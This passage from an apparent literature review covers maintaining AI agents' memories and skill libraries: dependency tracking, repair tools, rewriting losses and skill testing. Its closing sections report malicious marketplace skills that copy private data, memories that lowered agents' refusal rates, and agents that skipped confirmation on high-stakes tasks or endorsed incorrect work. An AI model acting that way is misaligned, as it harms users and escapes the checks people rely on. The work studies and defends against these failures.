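For the user who moved to York, the rule "the newest value wins" corrects only the address. The old bus route stays in memory because there is no newer one to replace it.

### Following the links

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, return to Doyle's approach. They describe PACMI as a truth maintenance system for memories in natural language. It replaces "in" and "out" with four states: active, needs verification, historical only, and superseded. When new information arrives, PACMI works as follows:

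1. A language model compares the information with up to six stored memories and classifies each relation, for example as a duplicate, an update or a contradiction. Fixed rules then correct some of these judgements.
2. The program marks a directly updated memory as superseded.
3. It follows the links from that memory. A memory that the old one supported now needs verification, and a decision that used such a memory becomes historical only. If two paths reach the same memory, the state further from "active" wins.
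4. When the user asks about the present, the program favours active memories. When the user asks about the past, it favours the old ones.
5. A model checks whether the question assumes something outdated. If it does, the program adds the old and the current fact to the prompt.

In one example, the agent recommends a hotel and then learns that it is sold out. The record of a free room is superseded, the claim that the hotel is suitable needs verification, and the decision to book it becomes historical only.

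For each of 100 cases, the researchers asked PACMI one question about the present, one with a false premise and one about the past. PACMI made 3 errors in 300 answers. The best alternative, modelled on a memory system that links related notes, made 29, all on the questions with false premises.

Most of this advantage came from checking the question. Without step 5, errors on the 100 false-premise questions rose from 3 to 50. Without step 3, the truth maintenance step, errors on all 300 questions rose only from 3 to 11, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). The cases may have been too small to show the value of truth maintenance. Each had six old memories, and the model usually saw five entries, which nearly always included the new information.

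The test more clearly supports keeping old memories. A method that had a model rewrite memories in place answered only 42% of the questions about the past, because the rewriting destroyed the earlier values.

PACMI's algorithm also omits Doyle's check for a second justification, so it would mark the Wharf Street gym as needing verification even though the office is still nearby. The benchmark could not expose this because every case has the same chain of three memories, none of which has a second justification.

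A larger limitation is that people wrote the links between memories into the benchmark. Doyle's system also received its justifications from the program that drew the conclusions. An agent that has saved "take the number 6 bus" as a plain sentence has no record of what that memory rests on.

### When nobody recorded the links

One remedy is to have a model infer the links afterwards. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as the PACMI study, presents one such method, StateGraph. StateGraph first collects pairs of memories that might be linked because they share a topic, a task or a phrase such as "so we can". It then asks a model whether the second memory in each pair would still hold if the first were no longer true and everything else stayed the same.

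Similarity between two memories does not show that one depends on the other. "Vegetarian" and "Green Door" are both about food, but so are many memories that do not depend on each other. StateGraph withdraws a memory only if a strict dependency fails and no independent reason to keep it remains, so it could keep the gym memory.

On 50 test cases written by the researchers, StateGraph achieved an F1 score of 79.5% for identifying the further memories that a change should invalidate, compared with 64.3% for their version of CUPMem. Its lead grew from 6.9 points for memories one link away to 26.0 points for those at least three links away. Removing either check on the links raised the rate of wrongly withdrawn memories, from 5.2% to 19.0% without the "would it still hold" question and to 21.0% without the search for other reasons.

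But StateGraph recovered the links themselves with an F1 of only 61.7%. The same model proposes a link, tests it and looks for other support, so it may make the same mistake at every stage. The evaluation used 50 cases and no significance tests, so the results are preliminary. *TRACE* (2026) also has a model look broadly for possible dependencies before a second step checks them, and acknowledges that it may miss some.

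The other remedy is to record the links between a memory and its reasons when the agent writes the memory. The reasons are usually in the agent's context then, but months later a failed reason and the memory that depended on it may never appear in the same context. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, built a system called Tether on this observation. They tested it with an agent that publishes software and other products and remembers which ones have passed a check.

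In one simulated history, a library called grouse depends on a model called aspen, and a key called onyx signs the model. All three pass. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that someone has revoked the key. Later still, the user asks the agent to publish grouse. The stored verdict "grouse passed" was true when the agent wrote it, and the news about the key did not mention grouse. The rule that the agent should apply is:

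```
an object passes  if  nothing is wrong with the object itself
                  and every object it depends on passes
```

Tether adds one field to each verdict that lists the exact versions the verdict depends on. Before the agent reads a verdict, a program follows these lists through the whole store. If the program reaches a failure or finds a newer version, it shows the verdict as unsettled, and the agent has to check again.

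With an ordinary memory of separate facts, the agent published 62% of the products that had failed because of something they depended on. With Tether it published 0.3%, and it made 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. These figures come from histories in which the user stated the dependencies in the same session as the check. In a smaller test, the researchers varied the timing:

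| When the user stated the dependencies | Links recorded | Failing products published with Tether | With separate facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same session as the check | 100% | 0.6% | 57.5% |
| In an earlier session | 84.0% | 9.4% | 58.9% |
| In a later session | 65.8% | 22.1% | 62.5% |

Almost all the failures came from missing links. The agent published 40 of 81 failing products when Tether was missing a link in the chain, but only 1 of 370 when it had every link. The results also depend on the model that writes the records. When Qwen3.5-35B-A3B both wrote the records and acted as the agent, the agent's failure rate was 30% even when the user stated the dependencies in the same session. This was partly because the model often failed to record a problem that the user mentioned only in passing.

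A cruder rule, which needs no links, withdraws every earlier verdict whenever anything fails. In the main test this was as safe as Tether but required 32% more checks, and in the test with separate sessions the agent published no failing products. The rule suits verdicts that an agent can recheck with a tool, but it suits personal memories less well because the agent would, for example, have to ask users about their diet again every time they changed address.

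*MemShift* (2026) warns that developers cannot reliably identify a memory's dependencies by automatically logging what the agent read before writing it. An agent may read forty notes and use only two, or rely on something that is in none of them. *MemShift* adds that a language model may lose information when it rebuilds a withdrawn memory, whereas a conventional program produces the same result each time.

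*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) recommends storing the source, the version and the reason with each claim. It also matters whether reasons are stored as one list or separately. Tether's single list works for software because a product needs every item on its list to pass. The gym needs two separate reasons because either the flat or the office is enough on its own. If the agent had stored "home in Leeds, office in Leeds" as one list, the move to York would have withdrawn the gym along with the bus.

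## What should happen after a fault is found?

The checkers of the 1980s and 1990s mostly left repairs to people. When ONCOCIN's checker reported a conflict, an oncologist had to decide which dose was right. *Refinement Complements Verification and Validation* (Craw, 1996) cites a study of expert-system projects in which reorganising and correcting knowledge took more time than any other phase. Some researchers therefore built refinement tools, which propose and sometimes test changes to the rules.

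### How KRUST repaired a rule base

When the medical expert system MYCIN reached a wrong conclusion, an early refinement tool called TEIRESIAS helped experts write new rules to correct it. *A System for Empirical Experimentation with Expert Knowledge* points out that TEIRESIAS did not work out how a new rule would affect earlier cases. The paper presents SEEK, a system that used results on stored cases to advise on changes.

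KRUST, by Susan Craw and Derek Sleeman, generated many possible repairs for one wrongly solved case and then eliminated most of them. Take the library whose rules both allow and forbid a staff member with an unpaid fine to borrow rare books. Suppose the librarian decides that the answer should be no. KRUST's method would then run as follows:

1. **Find the rules responsible.** The wrong answer comes from "if full privileges, then may borrow rare books".
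2. **Propose changes.** That rule could also require an account in good standing. Or the change could come one step earlier, with full privileges only for staff without fines. KRUST could also change a rule's priority or conclusion, or add a rule.
3. **Discard unpromising changes**, such as those that alter more than three things.
4. **Test the rest.** KRUST applies each remaining change to a copy of the rule base. It runs the copies on the original case and on cases that every version must get right, which Craw and Sleeman call "chestnuts". If staff with fines should still be able to book study rooms, and booking requires full privileges, the second repair fails.
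5. **Rank the survivors** on further cases and recommend the best.

In 60 trials on a rule base that recommended wines, about half of the winning repairs only made existing rules stricter, and a quarter added a rule.

KRUST's choice of repair depended heavily on the test cases. Craw and Sleeman (1995), in *Refinement in Response to Validation*, describe trials in which they deliberately damaged the wine rules. KRUST always generated the change that would restore the original rules, but always rejected it when the test cases favoured the damaged version. An agent's maintainers could also reject the right repair if they took their test cases from past runs that already contained the fault.

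Craw also proposed feeding KRUST the findings of checkers such as COVER. For a contradiction, an expert would first have to decide which conclusion was right, but KRUST could start on redundancy and loops without that decision. It would try breaking a loop at each rule in turn. If one rule subsumed another, KRUST would keep the narrower rule and make the broader one stricter, which is the right repair when the broader rule is missing a condition. Craw gives no results for this combination, and the European project that was meant to build it narrowed its scope to checking tools after 21 months.

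### When to check

Checking an entry takes the least work when someone writes it, because the checker can focus on what the change affects, as ONCOCIN's did. At a 1999 conference, Eric Gregoire argued for checking consistency step by step during development, since checking a finished knowledge base can take too much computation. According to Coenen (1999), in *The 5th European Symposium on Validation and Verification of Knowledge Based Systems*, Gregoire had tried this on knowledge bases of up to 100,000 clauses. An agent can also record the reasons for a memory when it writes the memory, as Tether does, but a check at that point won't catch problems caused by later changes, such as a user's move to another city.

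A periodic check can compare entries from different sessions. Anthropic offers one for agent memories as a research preview. Anthropic's *Dreams* explains that the model reads the memory store and records of past sessions, then writes a new store, merging duplicates and replacing outdated entries. The old store does not change, so a developer can discard the new one. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) adds that developers can let the changes take effect automatically or review them first. Between runs, the agent works with any faults that have accumulated.

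Checking an entry when the agent reads it uses the latest information. Tether follows a verdict's dependencies just before the agent relies on it, and the guard described earlier blocks the wrong skill when the agent tries to open it. These checks add work to every use and cover only the entries the agent opens. A team could reasonably use all three kinds of check: quick comparisons when an entry is written, periodic searches for duplicates and conflicts, and a freshness test when an entry is read.

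### Maintaining a library with SkillOps

Song, Pu and Zhao (2026), in *SkillOps*, treat a skill library as software that needs regular maintenance. Their system describes each skill by a contract with five parts. For the invented skill `publish-release`, the contract might be:

| Part | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | what must hold before use | change ready, changelog written |
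| Operation | the procedure | run all tests, then publish |
| Artifact | what the skill produces | a live change with a version number |
| Validator | a check on the artifact | the site shows the new version number |
| Failure modes | known ways to fail | the tests run out of time |

Four kinds of link connect the contracts:

- **Dependency:** one skill's artifact supplies part of another's precondition, as the changelog does for `publish-release`.
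- **Compatibility:** the artifact also has the type that the next skill expects. If `write-changelog` produces a web page and `publish-release` expects plain text, there is a dependency without compatibility.
- **Redundancy:** two skills have equivalent preconditions and artifacts, like `run-tests` and `check-build`.
- **Alternative:** two skills reach the same goal by different operations, like `publish-release` and `urgent-fix`.

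SkillOps then computes a health score. With equal weights that add up to 1, the score of one skill is:

```
health = (U + (1 − R) + C + (1 − F) + (1 − G)) / 5

U  share of recent task calls that used the skill successfully
R  relative size of the skill's group of redundant skills
C  share of its dependency links that are also compatibility links
F  share of its runs that failed
G  1 if the skill has no validator, otherwise 0
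```

The library's score is the average of its skills' scores. A skill with U = 0.6, R = 0.5, C = 1, F = 0.1 and no validator scores 0.6. Adding a validator raises its score to 0.8, even if the validator checks nothing useful. A sound skill for rare emergencies scores poorly because agents seldom use it.

The five repairs are simple. *Merge* keeps the more useful of two redundant skills. *Repair* restores missing scripts or reference files from a copy with the same body. *Retire* removes a low-utility skill only if a duplicate exists, which protects the emergency skill. *Add-validator* copies a checklist from a matching skill, and the fifth repair inserts a conversion between incompatible types. A pass over 2,000 skills costs less than a cent, but at that price the merge rule looks only for identical text and would miss differently worded duplicates such as `run-tests` and `check-build`.

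Song and colleagues tested SkillOps on ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks described in text. With its own planner and a library of 200 skills, it solved 79.5% of the tasks, 8.8 percentage points more than the best alternative, which had a language model rank the skills and build a plan. Much of this result comes from the planner, since SkillOps still solved 71.9% of the tasks without library maintenance but only 15.7% without its planning stage. In a separate comparison, a language-model planner that received the same structured details of each task also reached 79.5%.

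The test of SkillOps as an add-on says more about maintenance, because the agents stayed the same and only the library changed. The paper's summary gives gains of 0.68 to 2.90 points for agents that rely on retrieval. The detailed results list these gains:

| Agent | Gain from a maintained library |
|---|---|
| Search by keywords and similarity | 2.90 points |
| SkillWeaver, which repairs skills during a task | 2.46 points |
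| Search by similarity | 1.12 points |
| Search by keywords | 1.00 points |
| Search along dependency links | 0.80 points |
| Language-model planner | 0.50 points |
| ReAct, which receives the whole library as text | none |

Even these gains may not carry over to current agents. The experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and counted a plan as correct only if it matched the reference sequence step for step. Only 229 real skills were available, so the larger libraries contain artificially damaged copies. One kind of damage changed a skill's name but not its body, which is the easiest case for a merge rule that looks for identical bodies. SkillOps stayed at about 80% with 2,000 skills while the best alternative scored 49.4%, but a real library would have fewer faults that are this easy to detect.

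### Deciding how to merge

SkillOps can't merge two skills that give different instructions for the same job. Huang and colleagues built SkillFusion for this problem. It first uses a language model to split each skill into single instructions and record each one's type (format, behaviour, tool, priority or style) and when it applies. It then compares two instructions if they have the same type and can apply at the same time. As a fallback, it also compares pairs if their type or scope is uncertain, one instruction always applies, or their meanings are similar.

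A model then labels each pair, and a second, more sceptical request re-examines the uncertain labels. The repair depends on the label:

- **Hard conflict.** If the two instructions suit different situations, SkillFusion writes a condition, such as "publish at once if the site is down, otherwise test first". If they don't, it gives one priority and keeps the other as a fallback.
- **Soft conflict.** It writes one instruction that satisfies both, then checks it against each original. If either check fails, it treats the pair as a hard conflict.
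- **Redundancy.** It keeps the more specific or complete wording.

Huang and colleagues used SkillFusion to merge five public skills for each of three benchmarks, and compared it with a model that freely rewrote the same skills, criticised its draft and revised it. SkillFusion's success rate was 4.8 points higher on spreadsheet tasks, 4.0 on web tasks and 3.8 on programming tasks. These differences were consistent over three runs, but every run used the same merged skills, so the experiment can't show how much the results would vary if each method merged the skills again.

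The most useful result for anyone designing a checker is that catching more conflicts can make a system perform worse if it also raises more false alarms. On 300 pairs that people had labelled, 60 of them incompatible, the strict comparison by type and scope found 36 of the 60. The fallback raised this to 50, with nine false alarms. Comparing every pair found 55, with 24 false alarms. When a person reviews the findings, a false alarm wastes a few minutes, but in SkillFusion it can trigger an unnecessary edit. In a test with 60 source instructions, the version with the fallback preserved 54, while the version that compared every pair preserved 43. The version that compared every pair also solved fewer spreadsheet tasks, 45.7% instead of 48.8%.

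Even the better version loses some instructions. Across the three benchmarks, SkillFusion preserved 324 of 346 instructions, and free rewriting preserved 314. Huang and colleagues classified 30 failures of free rewriting. In nine, the model omitted the conditions under which an instruction applied. In seven, it settled on a vague compromise, and in four, it changed the meaning while removing duplicates.

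### What repeated rewriting does

The losses can be much larger when a model repeatedly rewrites the same store. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that revised all its notes after every task on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps. After 60 steps, the notes had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent achieved without any notes. The researchers call this "context collapse".

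The ACE system avoids full rewrites. It keeps notes as separate items, each with an identifier and a count of how often it helped or did harm. A model proposes new items, and an ordinary program adds them. The program also removes items that mean nearly the same as another, either after each update or only when the context is full.

The collapse was observed in a single case study, but later experiments found a similar decline in more systems. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model wrote lessons from the correct solutions to those puzzles, revising the lessons after each solution. By the tenth round, it solved only 10 of the 19. When it instead wrote its lessons from all the solutions together, it still solved all 19.

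Some of that drop could be chance, because the researchers had picked puzzles that the model had already solved. But over ten repetitions with 33 puzzles, average accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds of updates. Seven memory systems, including ACE, also declined from their best result in at least one test, so separate items do not prevent the problem completely. Stronger models do not prevent it completely either. Four recent models that managed their own memories all improved at first and then declined, although Claude Sonnet 5 still ended above its score without memory.

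To find the cause, the researchers restricted what an update could do:

| Permitted update | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and rewrite lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the original records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

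In these experiments, deleting lessons helped and rewriting them did the most damage. Rewritten lessons often lost the conditions under which they applied, which was also the most common fault Huang and colleagues found in merged skills. Because a model revised the lessons continually, the experiments don't show whether a single repair of a known fault would also be harmful. The results do support occasional repairs over constant ones, and they are a good reason to keep the original records. Anthropic's *Dreams* follows both principles, though its documentation does not show whether the new store works better than the old one.

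### Repairs that need a person

A program can make a repair by itself if it can establish that nothing is lost, or if a mistake would do little harm and be easy to undo. Deleting one of two identical skills loses nothing, provided that no other skill calls the deleted one by name. Restoring a missing script from an identical copy also loses nothing. Wrongly marking a memory as "needs verification" is easy to undo and leads at worst to an unnecessary check.

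A person needs to resolve a conflict between instructions unless someone has already decided which takes priority. SkillFusion lets a model choose, which may be acceptable when the conflict is between two spreadsheet libraries, but not when it is between two rules about patient data. Huang and colleagues themselves recommend human approval for consequential actions. A person also needs to decide what to do with two differently worded skills for the same job, because either may contain a prohibition that the other lacks, or someone may have deliberately kept a narrow skill alongside a general one.

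For most other faults, KRUST's division of labour still makes sense. A program proposes several small edits, tests each one on cases that must not fail, and shows a person the edits that pass. With an agent, each test has to run several times because the results vary. Even small edits need testing, since agents in Fan and colleagues' study sometimes did worse after a minimal repair. The reviewer should see the changed lines next to the old ones, since a missing condition is easy to overlook in a rewritten file.

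## How far can checks find missing or false knowledge?

A checker can find a gap only if it has a list of what the entries should cover, and it cannot find a falsehood without evidence from outside the knowledge base. ONCOCIN's tables supplied such a list, but MYCIN's developers had none. Their tool TEIRESIAS instead used cases that MYCIN had got wrong to look for gaps in its knowledge.

### How TEIRESIAS found a missing rule

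Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, demonstrates TEIRESIAS by deleting one of MYCIN's rules and letting an expert discover the loss. MYCIN then wrongly names the bacterium Pseudomonas as a likely cause of a patient's infection and misses two other bacteria. TEIRESIAS traces the error backwards with the expert:

1. Rule 184 led to Pseudomonas. The expert considers the rule correct but says it should not have applied here. It requires the organism's category to be unknown, and MYCIN should have worked out that the category was Enterobacteriaceae.
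2. Two existing rules can establish that category. Neither applied to this patient, and the expert agrees that neither should have.
3. A rule must therefore be missing. TEIRESIAS asks for one that concludes "Enterobacteriaceae" and applies to this patient.

The expert supplies the rule, TEIRESIAS runs the case again, and all three errors disappear. This question about one case is much easier to answer than a general one about what the program should know. The example also shows that an expert system with a gap in its knowledge can still give an answer. Here the gap left the category unknown, which allowed another rule to give a wrong answer.

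### Conditions that similar rules share

TEIRESIAS also compared each new rule with a rule model, a statistical summary of the existing rules on the same topic. It built the model for an organism's category from six rules. In that model, rules that mentioned the type of infection and the site of the culture usually also mentioned where the organism had entered the body. The expert's new rule had the first two conditions but not the third, so TEIRESIAS offered to add it, using the value in the patient's record, the gastrointestinal tract. The expert accepted this suggestion but rejected another, to add a conclusion about the organism's identity.

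A similar program could suggest steps missing from skills. If most of a team's skills for changing a database begin with a backup, the program could suggest adding one to a new skill that lacks it. But it would also pass on the team's bad habits. Davis warns that rule models help only if the existing rules are correct and typical of future ones.

At an expert's request, TEIRESIAS could also list the topics with the weakest models, based on the number and strength of the rules behind them. The list might show, for example, that only two rules could identify enterococcus. A low count does not prove that rules are missing, because three or four rules may cover one subject completely while a hundred are too few for another. Davis saw no easy way to tell from a knowledge base's contents alone that it was incomplete.

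### Why an agent's gaps are harder to see

The website team from the earlier example could list parameters such as whether the site is up and whether a change is ready. But a user may also ask the team's agent to translate a page or find out why the hosting bill has doubled. No fixed set of parameters describes all such requests, so nobody can draw up the table that ONCOCIN's method requires.

An agent without a suitable skill also improvises, and the result may look finished. In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents write code that loads a program's settings, with and without a skill for Viper, a library for this purpose. With the skill, the agents used Viper in all 40 runs. Without it, they used Viper in only 20 and often wrote their own loader instead. These loaders passed the agents' own tests but failed the benchmark's tests. A team without independent tests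 might never have noticed that its agent lacked a skill.

### Lists to check against

A written policy can serve as a list of what an agent's rules should cover. Sun, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, present a system that turns such documents into condition-action rules. A language model first marks every passage that requires, forbids, recommends or permits something. It then writes the rules and attaches to each a copy of the passage it came from. An ordinary program makes two checks:

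- **Source.** The copied passage must appear in the document. If there is no exact match, the program accepts a similarity above 0.85, where 1 means identical. Otherwise it discards the rule.
- **Coverage.** Each marked passage must overlap the source text of at least one remaining rule by 50% or more. If a passage fails, the model tries again to write a rule for it. The program logs any passage that still fails.

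The system extracted 119 rules from Wikipedia's roughly 15,000-word policy on neutral writing and scored above 0.94 on both checks. With these rules, a model repaired 68.2% of 107 sentences that violated the policy. When the researchers skipped the verification stage, it repaired 64.5%, a difference of only four sentences.

Rules can score high on coverage and still be incomplete, because the program counts only passages that the model has marked and misses any that the model overlooked. The program also compares only the copied passage, not the rule's condition and action, so a rule that quotes the right passage but reverses its meaning would pass both checks.

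A single task can also provide a list of operations that a skill should support. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* divided 23 tasks into basic operations and ranked candidate skills by how well they supported those operations. This raised the pass rate of the top-ranked skill by 4.35 to 5.80 percentage points (roughly one task in 23) compared with ranking by relevance. Any unsupported operations are gaps in the skill for that task, but the next task may require operations that aren't on the list.

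Failed runs are another source of evidence. Following the order of TEIRESIAS's questions, a maintainer should check whether an existing skill should have applied before writing a new one. *Lost in Implicit Routing* found that agents with large libraries often loaded no skill even though the right one was available. Writing another skill after such a failure would only create a duplicate. Successful runs that needed many attempts are also worth examining.

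In *Automating Skill Acquisition through Large-Scale Mining of Open-Source Agentic Repositories*, Bi, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose taking new skills from public code. They look for procedures that work, recur, took expertise to discover and can be adapted to other tasks. This can enlarge a library, but it doesn't show which skills a particular agent lacks.

### Lessons that are false or too broad

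A false entry can be consistent with everything else in the store. Suppose an automated test fails at random 60% of the time. After one failure, an agent clears a cache and reruns the test. The test passes, so the agent saves the lesson "if this test fails, clear the cache". Clearing the cache does nothing, but the test had a 40% chance of passing anyway. No other entry contradicts the lesson, and later successes will seem to confirm it.

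A lesson can also be right in one situation and wrong in others. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asked agents to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up, and the agents later acted on high-stakes tasks without checking. In another scenario, a request for kindness led agents to endorse incorrect work. Nobody was trying to mislead the agents. The researchers designed the scenarios to reveal such failures and tested mostly one family of models, so the results do not show how common the problem is in ordinary use.

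The memory about confirmation needed a condition, such as "only during this clean-up". A checker could require every lesson to state when it applies, but it could not detect whether that condition was too broad.

### Running tasks with and without a skill

To find out whether an entry helps, a team has to run the agent with and without it. *SWE-Skills-Bench* does this with 98 public skills for software work. For each skill, a language model wrote ten requirements that the skill should help with, and tests to check the results. Agents attempted each requirement once with the skill and once without it, starting from the same state. Four combinations of model and harness produced 3,920 pairs of runs.

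On average, the agents passed 76.6% of the checks without a skill and 76.9% with one. Four skills helped, two hurt, and 92 had no statistically significant effect. An earlier version of the study, which Yan and colleagues cite, found no improvement for 39 of 49 skills.

Even the six significant results need caution. If all 98 skills had no effect, testing each at the usual 5% level would still produce about five significant results by chance. The largest effects are harder to dismiss. The Viper skill raised the pass rate by 17.7 points, and a skill for asynchronous programming lowered it by 17.0. Each effect had the same direction in all four combinations.

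The other 92 skills may still be useful. Ten requirements per skill are too few to detect a small effect, and the tests, which checked whether the code met its requirements, would miss the value of a safety rule like the ban on changing git.

A skill can do harm even if its contents are correct. One skill in the benchmark has templates for automated workflows and gives the folder where such files normally belong, but one task required a different folder. Without the skill, Claude Haiku 4.5 used the required folder and passed all 16 checks. With the skill, it used the skill's folder instead and failed 14 of them. A checker that compared the skill with the official documentation would have found nothing wrong.

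The result of such a test may not apply to another agent. With the same model, the measured effect of 40 of the 98 skills changed direction between Codex and Claude Code. Some of these changes are probably noise, because the agents attempted each requirement only once per condition. But *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* also found that on 36.78% of tasks, the same skills helped some combinations of model and harness and hurt others. A team should repeat its tests when it changes the model or the harness.

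*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) describes two systems that test stored knowledge as part of maintaining it. SkillOpt accepts a change to a skill only after evaluating it on separate tasks, and ReMe updates or removes memories according to how useful they later prove.

### Planted skills

Someone may also publish a harmful skill on purpose. The skill can do its advertised job and be consistent with the rest of the library while, for example, copying private data.

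Estimates of how common such skills are depend heavily on definitions. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scanned 31,132 marketplace skills collected in December 2025 and found at least one "vulnerability" in 26.1%. The term covers careless and risky patterns as well as malicious ones. In 5.2% of the skills, the patterns were severe enough to suggest malicious intent.

In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,309 skill listings in July and August 2026 and judged about one in twenty to be malicious or suspicious. They left out the most and least popular skills, so the figure does not describe whole marketplaces. Reviewers then read 140 of the apparently harmless listings in full and found no missed threats. With a sample of that size, the miss rate could still be up to about 2.1%, or more than a hundred listings.

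Scanners often disagree about individual skills. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared three scanners on the registry ClawHub and found that their verdicts differed for 23,702 of 61,990 skills. On a much smaller set that people had also judged, the scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills people considered worth flagging.

A scanner that catches more may also raise many false alarms. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), one scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. If 5% of a marketplace's skills were malicious and these error rates held, scanning 1,000 skills would produce about 568 warnings, of which only about 46 would be correct.

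A skill's own list of tools is also an unreliable guide to what the skill can do. The list in the header lets the agent use those tools without asking for confirmation, but does not stop it from using others. Pandey and colleagues found that 59% of the listings that declared any tools understated what the skill could do.

### Harmless entries that make an agent less safe

An agent's store can weaken its safety behaviour even if nobody has planted anything in it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested a coding agent before and after it accumulated strategies from past tasks. Its refusal rate for harmful instructions fell by 45%, and the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

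Other studies also separate the effect of memory from that of the model. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) gave agents with and without memory the same ordinary emails in the same order, and the agents with memory gave more unsafe responses. *MemEvoBench* (2026) found that attacks succeeded much less often when the accumulated memory was removed. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) uses a before-and-after test in which the model stays fixed and only its stored experience changes.

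Skills can have the same effect. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that useful, harmless skills, including some curated by experts, led agents to take unsafe actions when a request was harmful. The experiments covered five models and three benchmarks. The effect probably occurs because a skill helps the agent carry out a procedure but not judge whether the request is acceptable.

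### Safety rules as constraints on new entries

A team could try to prevent this by treating its safety rules as semantic constraints and comparing each new entry with them. Suppose one rule is "never delete data without confirmation". The check would give these results for three invented entries:

| New entry | Conflict with the rule? | Possible harm later |
|---|---|---|
| Skip confirmation during clean-ups | yes | The agent deletes something important |
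| The user prefers quick work without questions | not openly | The agent stops asking for confirmation |
| To close an account, ask for confirmation, then run these commands | no | Someone asks the agent to close another person's account |

The check would probably catch the first entry, and the team could then limit it to temporary files. A language model might notice the risk in the second, but if it rejected every such preference, the agent could learn little about its users. The third is a correct procedure that already follows the rule, and the harm comes from combining it with a particular request.

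KB-Reducer could find harmful combinations in advance because all the permitted inputs were known. An agent's requests are open-ended, so a check on new entries cannot do the same. The safety rules also have to apply just before the agent acts, because the request and the proposed action are not both known until then. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* reports that checking actions before execution reduced violations while preserving the skills' benefits. Checks at this stage also matter for memories, because the failures in *The Memory Trap* arose both when agents wrote memories and when they used them.

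As the store grows, a team can also retest the agent on the same set of harmful requests that it must refuse, much as KRUST tested each repair on its "chestnuts". This could reveal a gradual decline in refusals even if no single entry looks dangerous.

### Records of origin and human review

When a test reveals a problem, the maintainers need to find the entry responsible and learn why it is there. MYCIN's experts had sometimes found old rules that seemed to make little sense and wondered why anyone had added them. TEIRESIAS prompted experts to explain each new rule and stored the explanation with the author's name, the date and the patient's case.

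WikiTrace, the system in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, links each stored lesson to the evidence behind it, so the agent can check that evidence before relying on the lesson. The evidence for the lesson about the cache would be only one success, which is a good reason to test the lesson but doesn't prove it false. A record of origin also lets the team find everything that came from a source that later turns out to be malicious.

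A person still has to make some decisions, but public registries show little sign of human review. Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of ClawHub's listings had no stars or comments, though users may have read some of them without leaving either.

Pandey and colleagues use their reviewers' time selectively. Their system can usually raise a skill's threat rating automatically, but only a person can lower it. A team could do the same with its own store, letting a program tighten or suspend an entry but requiring a person to approve any change that relaxes a safety rule.
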